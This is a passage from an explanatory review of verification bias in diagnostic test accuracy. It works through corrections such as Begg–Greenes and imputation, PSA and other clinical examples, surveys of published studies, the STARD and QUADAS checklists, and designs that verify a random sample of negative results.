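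The extra error is probably an artefact. A sample of 200 contains about 20 diseased patients, and drawing them at random adds an error of about 11 points. Combining this with the weighting estimate's error of 14.3 points gives 18.0, almost exactly the printed figure. The same calculation gives 21.6 for the older bootstrap and 15.1 for the balanced version. A single random sample would produce errors of this size, but averaging 1,000 samples should remove nearly all of the added error. On the diaphanography data, the new methods give almost the same estimates and intervals as ordinary weighting. Their main advantage is that they produce a complete data set that researchers can analyse with standard software.

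The simulation also leaves out the situation that worried Cronin and Vickers, a study with no verified false negatives, because Arifin and Yusof discarded every data set in which any cell of the two-by-two table was empty. With 200 patients, 10 percent diseased and a sensitivity of 90 percent, about 45 percent of studies would have no verified false negatives. In that setting, every correction underestimated sensitivity, by 6 to 7 points for most methods and 10 to 12 for multiple imputation. If we put the discarded studies back with a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent, the Begg–Greenes average rises from about 84 to 91 percent, close to the true 90 percent. Discarding them also explains why the naive estimate, at about 91 percent, looked better than any correction, a result that Arifin and Yusof call counterintuitive.

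Imputation's larger error is consistent with the thallium data, where it also gave a lower sensitivity than Begg–Greenes. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test* simulates missing index test results instead of missing diagnoses. It also advises caution with imputation when samples are small, the disease is rare and many values are missing.

Arifin and Yusof did not report coverage. Between 45 and 64 percent of their simulated patients were verified, compared with 18 percent in the thallium study and 10 percent in the diaphanography study, so the simulation gives little evidence of how the methods behave when so few patients are verified.

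### Breaking the missing-at-random assumption

The simulations so far let only the test result affect verification. Hu and colleagues also ran one in which diseased patients had about 7.4 times the odds of verification of healthy patients with the same test result and recorded features. The true area under the curve was 0.776:

| Method | Average area, 5,000 patients | Average area, 10,000 patients |
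|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Correction assuming missing at random | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 0.775 | 0.776 |

The ordinary correction removed about 70 percent of the bias, so it was worth making. But the remaining error comes from the assumption, and it did not shrink when the number of patients doubled.

When the simpler assumption holds and data are missing at random, the more general method is less accurate than the ordinary correction. With 5,000 patients, its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, was 23 percent higher. Hu and colleagues also tested the method with slightly wrong models, by adding a squared term that it left out. The estimated area remained accurate, but the 95 percent intervals for sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 10 percent contained the true value only 90 percent of the time with 5,000 patients and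 84 percent with 10,000.

Coverage also gets worse as the sample grows when researchers wrongly assume that data are missing at random. To Duc, Chiogna and Adimari (2016), in *Estimation of the Volume Under the ROC Surface*, simulated a disease with three ordered stages. They measured accuracy as the chance that the test puts three random patients, one from each stage, in the right order. A useless test has a one in six chance. In one scenario the true value was 0.387, but doubly robust estimates that assumed data were missing at random averaged about 0.346 at every sample size. Coverage fell from 84.5 percent with 250 patients to 76.5 percent with 500, because the intervals became narrower around the wrong value. The paper also lists 76.5 percent for 1,500 patients, but the bias and standard error it reports imply coverage nearer 60 percent.

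Methods that model the effect of disease on verification did better, but only in large studies. In the other scenario, one of the numbers describing that effect had a true value of −2, and its average estimate was −1.0 with 250 patients and −1.95 with 1,500. To Duc and colleagues recommend at least 500 patients, and preferably more. Even that may be optimistic, because they generated the data from the same kind of model they then fitted.

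To Duc and colleagues also tried the methods on real patients whose diagnoses they knew. Among 1,209 people in an Alzheimer's research cohort, they hid the diagnoses of about 66 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease, 16 percent of those with mild cognitive impairment and none of those with normal cognition. The test measured the level of tau protein in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. With every diagnosis available, its accuracy on the three-stage measure was 0.338. The corrections that assumed the diagnoses were missing at random gave 0.362 to 0.373. The more general corrections came closer, at 0.333 to 0.352, even though their model did not match the way the diagnoses had been hidden. This is encouraging, but it is only one experiment, and the confidence intervals of the missing-at-random corrections also included 0.338.

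## Clinical data: corrected estimates and a trial that biopsied most men

Researchers rarely go back and biopsy the patients a study left unverified, so most corrections of clinical data go unchecked. The blood test for prostate cancer is a partial exception. In 2003 an American team corrected the test's measured accuracy for verification bias, and over the next two years a large trial reported biopsy results for most of its participants, including thousands of men with a normal blood test.

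The test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that leaks from the prostate into the blood. Its level rises with cancer, but also with age and harmless enlargement of the prostate. At the time, the usual cutoff for recommending a biopsy was 4.1 nanograms per millilitre.

### Correcting the PSA test

Rinaa Punglia, Anthony D'Amico and colleagues published the correction in the New England Journal of Medicine. Karr (2003), in *Lowdown on PSA levels*, describes their method. Of 6,691 men in a St. Louis screening study, 705 (11 percent) had a biopsy. The biopsied men had a PSA above 2.6, a suspicious rectal examination, or both. The team fitted a logistic regression to the biopsy results, with features such as age, race and family history, and used it to estimate the chance of cancer in the other men.

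| Age | Area under the ROC curve, uncorrected | Area, corrected | Corrected sensitivity at 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 18% |
| 60 or older | 0.62 | 0.72 | 35% |

After correction, the usual cutoff missed 82 percent of cancers in the younger men and 65 percent in the older ones. Punglia and colleagues suggested lowering it to 2.6, especially for younger men. D'Amico told Karr that the lower cutoff would double the number of cancers found in younger men, which on these figures would raise sensitivity from 18 percent to about 36 percent.

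The method assumes that the data are missing at random, and Punglia and colleagues acknowledged that an unrecorded factor might have affected both the decision to biopsy and the risk of cancer. Overlap was also a problem because, under the rule Karr gives, a man with a PSA below 2.6 had a biopsy only if his rectal examination was suspicious. Most men in the study had a low PSA and a normal examination, and the regression had almost no biopsy results from similar men.

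### How the area can rise while sensitivity falls

The correction makes the test look better overall, even though it reveals many missed cancers, because it also lowers the false-positive rate, which raises the area under the curve. The same happened with the radiologist's graded scans.

Suppose that at a single cutoff, sensitivity is 90 percent and specificity 20 percent among men who had a biopsy, and that doctors were nine times as likely to biopsy a man with a positive test. The odds formula for verification bias gives a corrected sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 69 percent. With only one cutoff, the area under the ROC curve is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it rises from 0.55 to 0.60 even though sensitivity drops by 40 points.

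The same thing happens across many cutoffs, where the area under the curve measures how often a man with cancer has a higher PSA than a man without it. In the biopsied group, PSA is worse at telling these men apart because many of the men without cancer had a biopsy because their PSA was high. The correction adds back thousands of men without cancer whose PSA was low, which raises the area because most men with cancer have higher levels. It also adds some men with cancer and low PSA, which lowers the area, but in St. Louis the first effect was larger.

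A doctor who uses one cutoff should therefore look at the sensitivity and specificity at that cutoff. The area under the ROC curve also reflects performance at cutoffs that nobody would use because they would send half of all healthy men for a biopsy.

### What one more missed cancer would do

The corrected area of 0.86 depends heavily on the men with the lowest PSA levels. Cronin and Vickers noticed that the published tables and graphs for men under 60 show a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent at cutoffs below 0.9. This implies that the study found no cancer in men under 60 with a PSA below 0.9, who were about half of the 4,556 men in that age group.

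Cronin and Vickers then asked what would have happened if a biopsy had found one. Under simple assumptions, sensitivity at 0.9 would have fallen from 100 to 80 percent and the area from 0.86 to 0.78. One man's result would have removed nearly half of the improvement from the correction. Punglia and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for their areas or sensitivities, so readers could not see this.

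A rough calculation suggests that the effect could be larger still. At a sensitivity of 80 percent, the newly inferred cancers make up a fifth of all cancers. The other four-fifths would still have a higher PSA than a healthy man 86 percent of the time, which contributes 0.8 × 0.86, or 0.69, to the area. The new cancers can rank above only the healthy men whose PSA is also below 0.9, about 55 percent of them, so they add at most 0.2 × 0.55, or 0.11. The area would therefore be between 0.69 and 0.80, depending on how low the missed man's PSA was. At 0.69, that single cancer would cancel out the whole correction.

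The corrected sensitivity at 4.1 is more robust. If the new cancers made up a fifth of the total, it would fall from 18 to about 14 percent, which would not change the practical conclusion.

### A trial that recommended a biopsy to every man

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial tested whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. It ran from 1993 to 2003 at 221 American centres and enrolled 18,882 healthy men aged 55 or older with a normal rectal examination and a PSA of 3.0 or less. Each man had a PSA test and a rectal examination every year for seven years. If his PSA rose above 4.0 or the examination was abnormal, the trial's doctors recommended a biopsy. At the end of the seven years, they recommended a biopsy to every man who had not been diagnosed with prostate cancer, whatever his PSA.

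*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen*, a 2005 paper by Thompson and colleagues, reports the results for the placebo group. Of 8,575 men with the necessary tests, 5,587, or 65 percent, had at least one biopsy, and 1,225 of them had cancer. These are the figures for detecting any cancer:

| PSA cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 38.9% |
| 2.1 | 52.6% | 72.5% |
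| 3.1 | 32.2% | 86.7% |
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 93.8% |

The area under the curve was 0.678. It was higher for more dangerous cancers, at 0.782 for those with a Gleason score of 7 or more and 0.827 for those with a score of 8 or more. Pathologists assign the Gleason score based on how abnormal the tissue looks.

The trial also showed how common cancer was among men with a normal PSA. Among the men who had the final biopsy, 2,950 had normal rectal examinations and a PSA that never rose above 4.0. Of these 2,950, 449 had cancer, and 67 (2.3 percent) had cancer with a Gleason score of 7 or more.

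### Which corrected figures held up

The trial confirmed the correction's main practical finding, that a PSA cutoff of 4.1 misses most of the cancers a biopsy can detect. Punglia and colleagues estimated sensitivity at 18 percent in younger men and 35 percent in older men, and the trial found 20.5 percent. The close match with the younger men is partly luck, because nearly all the men in the trial were over 60 when biopsied, so 35 percent is the fairer comparison. But the trial had excluded men whose PSA was above 3.0 at the start, which removed many cancers the test would have caught. Its sensitivity figure is therefore probably too low for men in general, and 35 percent could well have been right for the men in St. Louis.

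The correction also worked reasonably well for older men. The trial's area of 0.68 is between the uncorrected 0.62 and the corrected 0.72, and slightly nearer the corrected figure. The trial excluded men with a high PSA, which probably lowered its area and so further supports the correction.

The area of 0.86 for men under 60 is much harder to believe. The trial had too few men of that age to test it directly, but it found 16.6 percent of cancers in men with a PSA of 1.0 or less, whereas the St. Louis curve has no cancers below 0.9. Younger men have less cancer at every PSA level, but a complete absence at low levels more likely means that hardly any men with low PSA had a biopsy. The corrected area is also higher than the one the trial found for the highest-grade cancers, which the test detects best.

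The trial is an imperfect check because about a third of the men had no biopsy, and men with a PSA above 4.0 had an additional reason to have one. To gauge the possible effect, suppose that every man with a PSA of 4.1 or more had a biopsy. The published figures imply about 520 such men, which leaves roughly 5,070 biopsies among 8,050 other men, a rate of 63 percent. If only PSA affected who had a biopsy, the true sensitivity at 4.1 would be 14 percent and the specificity 96 percent, so the test would miss even more cancers than the trial reported.

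Biopsies also miss cancers, so *Sensitivity and specificity of prostate-specific antigen for prostate cancer detection*, another paper on the trial, describes its results as applying to "biopsy-detectable" cancer. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* (Harrison, Tilling and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which researchers took 12 needle samples from the prostates of cadavers. They found 36 to 53 percent of all cancers, depending on where they placed the needle, but 80 percent of the clinically significant ones.

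If the trial's biopsies found half of all cancers, they missed another 1,225 among the 4,362 men the trial counted as healthy. About 250 of the men whose cancer was found and about 270 of those counted as healthy had a PSA of 4.1 or more. The sensitivity of that cutoff for all cancers would then be between 10 percent, if none of those 270 had cancer, and 21 percent, if all of them did. Many of the missed cancers would be small ones that might never cause harm.

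In an editorial that Karr quotes, Fritz Schröder and Ries Kranse accepted that verification bias makes the PSA test's uncorrected accuracy misleading. They still opposed lowering the cutoff because it would lead to more diagnoses of harmless cancers, and they wanted evidence from randomised trials that screening saves lives.

Harrison and colleagues also illustrate a different approach, counting all unbiopsied men as healthy. They used data from ProtecT, a British trial in which 111,000 men had a PSA test. Doctors offered a biopsy to the roughly 10,000 men with a level of at least 3.0. Counting everyone below 3.0 as healthy automatically makes the sensitivity of that cutoff 100 percent.

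They warn that this estimate is too high, because 17 percent of men with a PSA below 3.0 in the American trial had cancer. ProtecT's men were younger, so their rate was probably lower. But even at a third of the American rate, about 5,700 of the 101,000 men below the cutoff would have had cancer. The trial diagnosed cancer in 3,096 men, so sensitivity would be about 35 percent.

### Heart scans and breast lumps

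No such trial has tested the other clinical corrections, but the data sometimes contain clues about whether to believe them. In *Effects of adjustment for referral bias on the sensitivity and specificity*, the ten-year study of 14,273 heart scans, the correction lowered sensitivity from 98 to 65 percent and raised specificity from 13 to 67 percent.

Cronin and Vickers found the corrected sensitivity stable, but they suspect that its reported confidence interval, 63 to 68 percent, is too narrow. The researchers who calculated the interval let the computer choose their model's features, but apparently didn't repeat that choice in each bootstrap sample. The counts also suggest that the interval is too narrow, because chance variation in the number of missed cases (32 among 97 verified patients) is enough by itself to give an interval of roughly 59 to 72 percent.

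A later paper, *Referral bias in the diagnostic performance of exercise testing with imaging*, pools published figures on how often doctors sent patients for angiography after a normal or abnormal exercise test. The lead researcher, Joseph Ladapo, says in Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2013) that here too the corrected sensitivity is much lower than earlier reports suggested. Pooling studies makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the concern that doctors refer the sicker patients among those with normal tests.

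A French study of breast lumps shows how that concern can undermine a correction. El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, evaluate a test in which a doctor draws cells from a lump through a thin needle. They used 1,820 tumours from the Gustave Roussy cancer centre. The preferred reference standard was histology, the examination of a piece of tissue. Many lumps with a negative needle test had 18 months of follow-up with breast imaging instead:

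| Needle test | Malignant on histology | Benign on histology | Malignant on follow-up | Benign on follow-up | Lost to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 803 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 26 |
| Negative | 24 | 115 | 1 | 471 | 160 |

The table leaves out 154 suspect results, which were neither positive nor negative, and 53 samples with too few cells. If researchers treat histology and follow-up as equally good, sensitivity is 97 percent. El Chamieh and colleagues instead treated every lump without histology as unverified. The Begg–Greenes correction then lowered sensitivity to 86 percent, and multiple imputation lowered it to 87 percent. Specificity stayed above 99 percent.

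The correction reaches 86 percent by applying the 17 percent malignancy rate among the 139 negative lumps with histology (24 cancers) to the 632 without it. This implies 109 undiscovered cancers, about 81 of them in the 472 lumps that had follow-up, but follow-up found one. For the estimate to be right, imaging would have had to miss nearly all of those 81 cancers for a year and a half, yet El Chamieh and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that it detects about 85 percent.

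More likely, doctors ordered histology when a lump worried them for other reasons. El Chamieh and colleagues included the imaging results in their imputation model, but they had no access to the physical examination findings, which also influenced who had histology. If we accept the follow-up results and apply the 17 percent rate only to the 160 lumps lost to follow-up, sensitivity is about 94 percent. If those lumps were as harmless as the ones with follow-up, it is 97 percent. In this case the uncorrected figure is probably closer to the truth than the corrected one.

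### A screening study with one informative biopsy

In the prostate screening study IP1-PROSTAGRAM, the correction hardly changed sensitivity. All 403 men in the analysis had a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA test, and doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. In all, 166 men had a biopsy, and 16 of them had clinically significant cancer, which the study defined as a Gleason score of at least 7. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* gives these estimates:

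| Test | Sensitivity, naive → corrected | Specificity, naive → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 87.5% → 87.9% | 50.7% → 78.9% |
| Ultrasound | 56.3% → 56.3% | 49.3% → 78.0% |
| PSA | 37.5% → 36.4% | 80.7% → 91.6% |

The rise in specificity is convincing, because most men with three negative tests surely didn't have significant cancer. The stable sensitivity is much weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 221 men with three negative tests, only one had a biopsy, after image-reading software flagged a possible lesion on his scan. He had no significant cancer, so the correction counted the other 220 as having none either.

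If that one biopsy had found a significant cancer, the same formula would have given an estimate of 221 significant cancers, and the corrected sensitivity of MRI would have been about 7 percent. Neither estimate deserves much trust. The paper notes that the method needs at least one verified man with three negative tests and treats this one as sufficient. One man is enough to avoid dividing by zero, but his result provides almost no information about the cancers that all three tests missed.

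A better guess uses the rate from the American trial, in which 2.3 percent of men with a normal PSA and rectal examination had significant cancer. At that rate, MRI would have missed five cases among the 221 men, and its sensitivity would be about 69 percent. The true sensitivity is probably higher, because these men also had a clear MRI scan.

### Two reference standards for one elbow test

Like the breast study, *Elbow extension test to rule out elbow fracture* (2008), a British study by Appelboam, Reuben and colleagues, mixed two reference standards. It tested a simple rule for emergency departments: a patient who can fully straighten the injured elbow probably has no fracture and may not need an X-ray. Being unable to fully straighten it counts as a positive test.

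Of 1,740 patients, 1,138 had a positive test, and X-rays showed a fracture in 521 of them. Among the 602 with a negative test, adults went home without an X-ray and had a telephone interview after 7 to 10 days. Children had an X-ray only if the clinician wanted one, and otherwise had the same interview. Patients who still had problems came back for an X-ray, and the researchers assumed the rest had no significant fracture.

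In total they found 17 fractures among patients with a negative test, which gave a sensitivity of 96.8 percent and a negative predictive value of 97.2 percent. These figures treat an uneventful telephone call as equivalent to a clear X-ray. But the fracture rates under the two standards were very different:

| Patients with a negative test | Number | Fractures found |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with an X-ray at the first visit | 58 | 2 (3.4%) |
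| Children with an X-ray at the first visit | 123 | 12 (9.8%) |
| Adults with telephone follow-up | 253 | 3 (1.2%) |
| Children with telephone follow-up | 164 | 0 |

De Groot and colleagues used this study to illustrate differential verification bias. They took the X-ray as the only reference standard and applied the Begg–Greenes correction, assuming that the 181 patients with a first-visit X-ray were a random sample of those with a negative test. The published counts include 14 fractures among these 181 patients, which implies about 47 among all 602 with a negative test. Sensitivity falls to 92 percent, and so does the negative predictive value, well below the 97 percent that de Groot and colleagues describe as desirable.

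Of the 181 X-rays that the paper describes as protocol violations, only the 58 taken of adults were violations. In 52 of those cases, the usual reason was that temporary staff didn't know or had misunderstood the protocol. That has little to do with how the elbow looked, so the adults could plausibly be a random sample. The 123 children had X-rays because clinicians chose to order them, presumably for the children they were worried about. Applying the children's rate to everyone therefore probably overstates the number of missed fractures.

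The adults give a fairer estimate. X-rays showed fractures in two of the 58 patients, which implies a negative predictive value of 96.6 percent, compared with the 98.4 percent that Appelboam and colleagues reported for adults. But with only two fractures, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 88 to nearly 100 percent, so the difference could be due to chance.

For children, the gap between 12 fractures in 123 and none in 164 is too large to be due to chance. Clinicians may have been good at spotting the children with fractures, or the telephone interviews may have missed small fractures that were healing on their own. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, because no child had both an X-ray at the first visit and an independent telephone assessment.

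How much this matters depends on what the test is for. Only two of the 17 known fractures needed an operation, both in adults with a break at the tip of the elbow. A parent who wants to know whether a bone is broken needs to know the test's accuracy against X-ray, while a department deciding whom to treat may care more about recovery. De Groot and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard. *Adjusting for differential verification bias* reports separate accuracies for the elbow data, using a Bayesian model that allows the two standards to differ in quality.

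## Surveys of published studies and the design rules that followed

The evidence so far comes from single tests or single studies, any of which could be unusual. To learn how much selective verification generally distorts published estimates of accuracy, researchers compare large numbers of studies. They find that partial verification has little average effect, largely because of how they measure accuracy.

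### Comparing flawed studies with sound ones

These comparisons start from meta-analyses, papers that pool the results of all the studies found on one question. Suppose a meta-analysis covers 20 studies of the same blood test, and five of them verified only some patients. If those five report higher accuracy than the other 15, the difference is a rough estimate of the bias. One meta-analysis has too few studies for a reliable estimate, so researchers repeat the comparison in many meta-analyses and average the results.

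Comparing studies with and without a flaw requires a single number for accuracy. The usual choice is the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of sensitivity multiplied by the odds of specificity. For the table of 200 patients in the first section, it is 4 × 1.5, or 6. If studies with a flaw averaged 9 and studies without it averaged 6, the *relative* diagnostic odds ratio would be 1.5. A value above 1 means tests look better in the flawed studies.

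Lijmer and colleagues made such a comparison in 1999. Studies that used different reference standards for different patients had about twice the diagnostic odds ratio of the others, but partial verification had no consistent effect. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the exercise on 31 other meta-analyses with 487 studies. Their regression model was, in simplified form:

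log odds ratio = α + β × S + Σ (γ + υ) × X + error

Here α is the overall accuracy of the test in a given meta-analysis, and S measures how readily results counted as positive in a study. Each X is 1 if the study has a particular flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The average effect of that flaw is γ, and υ is how much the effect in one meta-analysis differs from that average. Lijmer and colleagues had assumed that a flaw has the same effect on every test. Rutjes and colleagues dropped that assumption and got wider confidence intervals, even though they had 269 more studies.

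| Flaw | Studies with the flaw | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | Variance of the effect between meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial verification | 34 | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) | 0.0 |
| Differential verification | 99 | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) | 0.2 |

Neither effect is statistically significant, since both intervals include 1. The 60 percent increase for differential verification would also mean only a small change in sensitivity and specificity. The median test in these meta-analyses had a diagnostic odds ratio of 30, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of 85 percent if the two are equal. Raising the ratio by 60 percent would lift both to 87 percent.

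The effect of differential verification probably varies a good deal from test to test. A variance of 0.2 on the log scale implies a relative odds ratio between about 0.7 and 4 for most tests. Much depends on the second reference standard. *Verification bias* (O'Sullivan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of D-dimer, a blood test for clots in the deep veins. Patients with a positive result had an ultrasound scan, and those with a negative result had three months of follow-up. If the blood test missed a clot that dissolved by itself, follow-up would count the patient as healthy and the test as correct. A second standard whose errors are unrelated to those of the index test would instead tend to make the index test look worse.

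### Why a large bias can leave a small average effect

Partial verification bias can be harmful despite the figure of 1.1, because verification that depends only on the test result leaves the diagnostic odds ratio unchanged, as the second section showed. For the thallium heart scans, the correction lowered sensitivity by 16 points and raised specificity by 45, but the odds ratio stayed at 6.6. A comparison based on odds ratios would therefore find no bias in that study. Rutjes and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity.

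The same thing happens with a stool test for bowel cancer that detects hidden blood. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that separated the studies with verification bias from those without it. The odds ratios here are calculated from its pooled figures:

| Studies of the stool test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With verification bias | 70% | 88% | 17 |
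| Without verification bias | 36% | 96% | 13.5 |

Sensitivity is almost twice as high in the biased studies, but the relative odds ratio is only about 1.3, well inside the interval of 0.7 to 1.7. Verifying patients with positive results three or four times as often as the others would produce roughly this pattern. The two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, such as how advanced the cancers were, so selective verification may not explain the whole gap.

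*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) examined sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as overall accuracy. It found consistent evidence that both partial and differential verification had an effect. Across all the sources of bias it examined, effects were generally stronger for sensitivity. Because the review counted the studies that provided evidence of an effect, it gives no average effect size to compare with the 1.1.

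Some affected studies may also have been in the wrong group. The appendicitis study in the second section included only children who had had an operation, so every child in it was verified. A reader could easily class such a study as complete, although surgeons had already selected the children. Rutjes and colleagues point out that researchers who work from old records can have trouble finding patients who had the index test but no reference standard. If some of the 453 studies they classed as fully verified had lost patients in this way, the measured difference between that group and the other 34 studies would be too small.

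### How often studies verify selectively and correct for it

The broadest count is an old one from radiology. *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* (2011) covers four journals from November 2006 to October 2009. Of 776 articles that reported sensitivity or specificity, 211 (27 percent) had potential verification bias. The share ranged from 13 percent in the *European Journal of Radiology* to 36 percent in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*.

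Only 17 percent of the 211 articles acknowledged the problem. The survey didn't count corrections, but researchers who corrected for the bias would presumably have mentioned it, so probably fewer than one in five articles included a correction.

*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* lists several earlier surveys that also found the problem. One found unrecognised verification bias in 26 percent of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary disease. The second figure is unsurprising because the definitive test was angiography. The surveys covered different fields and used different definitions, so they can't show whether practice has improved.

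Researchers seem to correct for partial verification far more often when they planned it themselves. *Screening for Depression in the General Population* (2016) reviews 28 studies of a depression questionnaire, half of which had partial verification. In eight of those 14, researchers gave the reference standard to everyone who scored above a cutoff and to a random sample of the rest. All eight corrected for the sampling, mainly by inverse-probability weighting. The group is small, but these researchers had a clear advantage because they knew the verification probabilities and didn't have to model a doctor's decisions.

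In their 2019 review, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 51 methods, of which 48 correct for missing reference results or fill them in and three deal with differential verification. They listed only five clinical applications of the first group and one of the second. They suggest that the methods may be little used because they are complex and because clinical researchers may not read the statistical journals that publish them.

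Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because the same review lists 35 clinical applications of latent class analysis, which is at least as hard to understand. That method estimates accuracy from several imperfect tests when no definitive one is available. Researchers without a definitive test need some such method to get any result, but those with partly verified data can report the naive estimate, and reviewers often accept it. The count of corrections is probably also too low, because survey researchers who weight their samples may not describe this as correcting verification bias.

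### Reporting rules and checklists

In 2003 a group of researchers and journal editors issued the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies (STARD), a list of what a paper should report. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains the current version, which has 30 items. A paper should state how the researchers handled missing results for the index test and the reference standard (item 16), and include a diagram of the flow of participants (item 19) and a table of index test results against reference results (item 23).

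A good flow diagram lets readers correct for partial verification bias themselves. If it gives the number of patients with each index test result and how many in each group were verified, readers need only the results table as well to do the Begg–Greenes calculation. The calculation for the thallium scans used six counts. Readers can also see from the diagram whether the ratio of verification rates is close to 1 or close to 9.

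*Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* (2022) compared published studies with the STARD reporting checklist and found that 76 percent did not adequately report how they handled missing data.

STARD is for people who write up studies, while those who review other people's studies use a separate checklist, QUADAS. In the University of Bristol's copy of the original QUADAS, two of the 14 questions are whether "the whole sample or a random selection of the sample" was verified and whether patients received the same reference standard regardless of their index test result.

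The second version, from 2011, puts these matters under the heading "flow and timing". The University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* page gives four questions:

- Was there an appropriate interval between the index test and the reference standard?
- Did all patients receive a reference standard?
- Did all patients receive the same reference standard?
- Were all patients included in the analysis?

The reviewer answers yes, no or unclear to each question, and then judges whether the flow of patients could have biased the result. The answer to the second question has to be no whether a study verified a planned random sample of negatives or doctors picked the patients by instinct. The reviewer's final judgement matters more than the individual answers, because a study with a random sample can be corrected reliably and one that relied on instinct may not be. The depression review, which used the original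 version, similarly marked all 14 partly verified studies as having a problem, including the eight that sampled at random and corrected for it.

*Exploring the magnitude of verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that the QUADAS-2 checklist does not assess how large the bias is. A reviewer could get some idea of its size by applying the odds formula to the verification rates.

The third version, *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February, and the University of Bristol now recommends it over the second. It replaces the flow-and-timing section with one on analysis. Reviewers now rate each accuracy estimate instead of the whole study, which makes sense because one paper can contain both sound and biased estimates. Reviewers also compare the study with an ideal trial of the test.

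Early users of the new version still find verification problems in published studies. *Management of suspicious nodules in lung cancer screening* (2026) applied it to 25 studies and rated six at high risk of bias because of partial or differential verification. It recorded this in the section on the target condition, not the one on analysis. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026), a review of a tissue stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer, also lists selective verification among its main concerns.

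### A remedy for each kind of gap

Checklists come into play after a study is finished, when nobody can recover the missing biopsies. Naaktgeboren and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in the protocol how to deal with each kind of gap:

| Reason for the gap | What to do when planning the study | What to do with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Recruit enough patients to allow for losses | Analyse verified patients, and compare them with the rest |
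| Study design | Choose at random whom to verify, and justify the number | Correct for the sampling |
| Clinical practice | Record symptoms, signs and other test results that help predict the disease | Use weighting, or imputation if several factors matter |
| Infeasibility | Choose an alternative reference standard, often follow-up | Report predictive values for each index test result |

When gaps are due to clinical practice, the remedy is only as good as the records. In the hospital example from the fourth section, an extra box on the form for marking patients who looked unwell would have solved the problem. Asking doctors to write down their level of suspicion before they decide on a biopsy takes little effort and records at least part of a hunch.

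When the definitive test is infeasible, predictive values are easier to interpret than sensitivity. If every patient with an abnormal scan has a biopsy and everyone else has follow-up, each predictive value rests on a single reference standard, while sensitivity combines results from both. Naaktgeboren and colleagues add that follow-up may answer the more useful question of whether the index test predicts outcomes that matter to patients. In some cases, they would study whether using the index test improves patients' health instead of measuring its accuracy.

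### Verifying a random sample of negative results

Random sampling deserves the most attention because it guarantees what the statistical methods have to assume. If researchers verify everyone with a positive test and a random sample of those with a negative one, doctors' hunches cannot influence who is verified.

Naaktgeboren and colleagues give the example of a cervical screening test in which a clinician applies dilute acetic acid to the cervix and looks for abnormal areas. The reference standard was colposcopy with biopsy. Among women with no visible abnormality, only a random subset had colposcopy. These women had no visible lesion to target, so the doctors took several biopsies from random places on the cervix. This only partly solves the problem of where to biopsy, because random biopsies can still miss a small lesion.

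The hard part is deciding how many women to examine, since there is no formula for it. The simulations by Cronin and Vickers suggest aiming for a certain number of missed cases. The expected number is the number of negatives verified multiplied by the disease rate among them, but the researchers don't know that rate.

They can still make a guess and see what follows. Suppose that a study screens 10,000 women, of whom 100 have a precancerous lesion. The test detects 80 of them, and the other 20 are among 9,000 women with a negative result. The true sensitivity is 80 percent. If each woman with a negative result has the same chance of being selected, the study could expect the following:

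| Share of negatives verified | Women verified | Missed cases found, on average | Chance of finding none | Middle 95% of corrected sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 1 | 36% | 57–100% |
| 10% | 900 | 2 | 12% | 62–100% |
| 25% | 2,250 | 5 | 0.3% | 69–91% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 10 | Almost zero | 74–87% |

With a sample of 900, about one study in eight would find no missed cases and report a sensitivity of 100 percent. To expect 25 missed cases, researchers would have to verify 11,250 women with negative tests, more than the study has. The design removes the bias, but its estimate of sensitivity can still be very uncertain when the disease is rare.

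Researchers can do somewhat better by sampling more heavily where they expect missed cases. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed cases are among 1,000 women with borderline results. Verifying 900 women drawn evenly from all 9,000 would estimate the number of missed cases with a standard error of about 13. Verifying 340 of the borderline group and 560 of the other 8,000 would reduce it to about 10. But verifying 800 from the borderline group and only 100 from the rest would raise it to about 20, because each case found among the rest would count as 80.

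Researchers could instead keep drawing women at random until they have found a fixed number of missed cases. That would control the precision, but they couldn't tell an ethics committee beforehand how many women they would need to examine.

The risk of the reference standard also limits how many people with negative results a study can verify. O'Sullivan and colleagues recommend random sampling when a study has found few false negatives, but they warn that it is expensive and may expose healthy people to unnecessary harm. The Ugandan school study could examine 31 percent of the children who screened negative because its reference standard was a harmless ultrasound. Few ethics committees would approve coronary angiography for thousands of people with normal heart scans.

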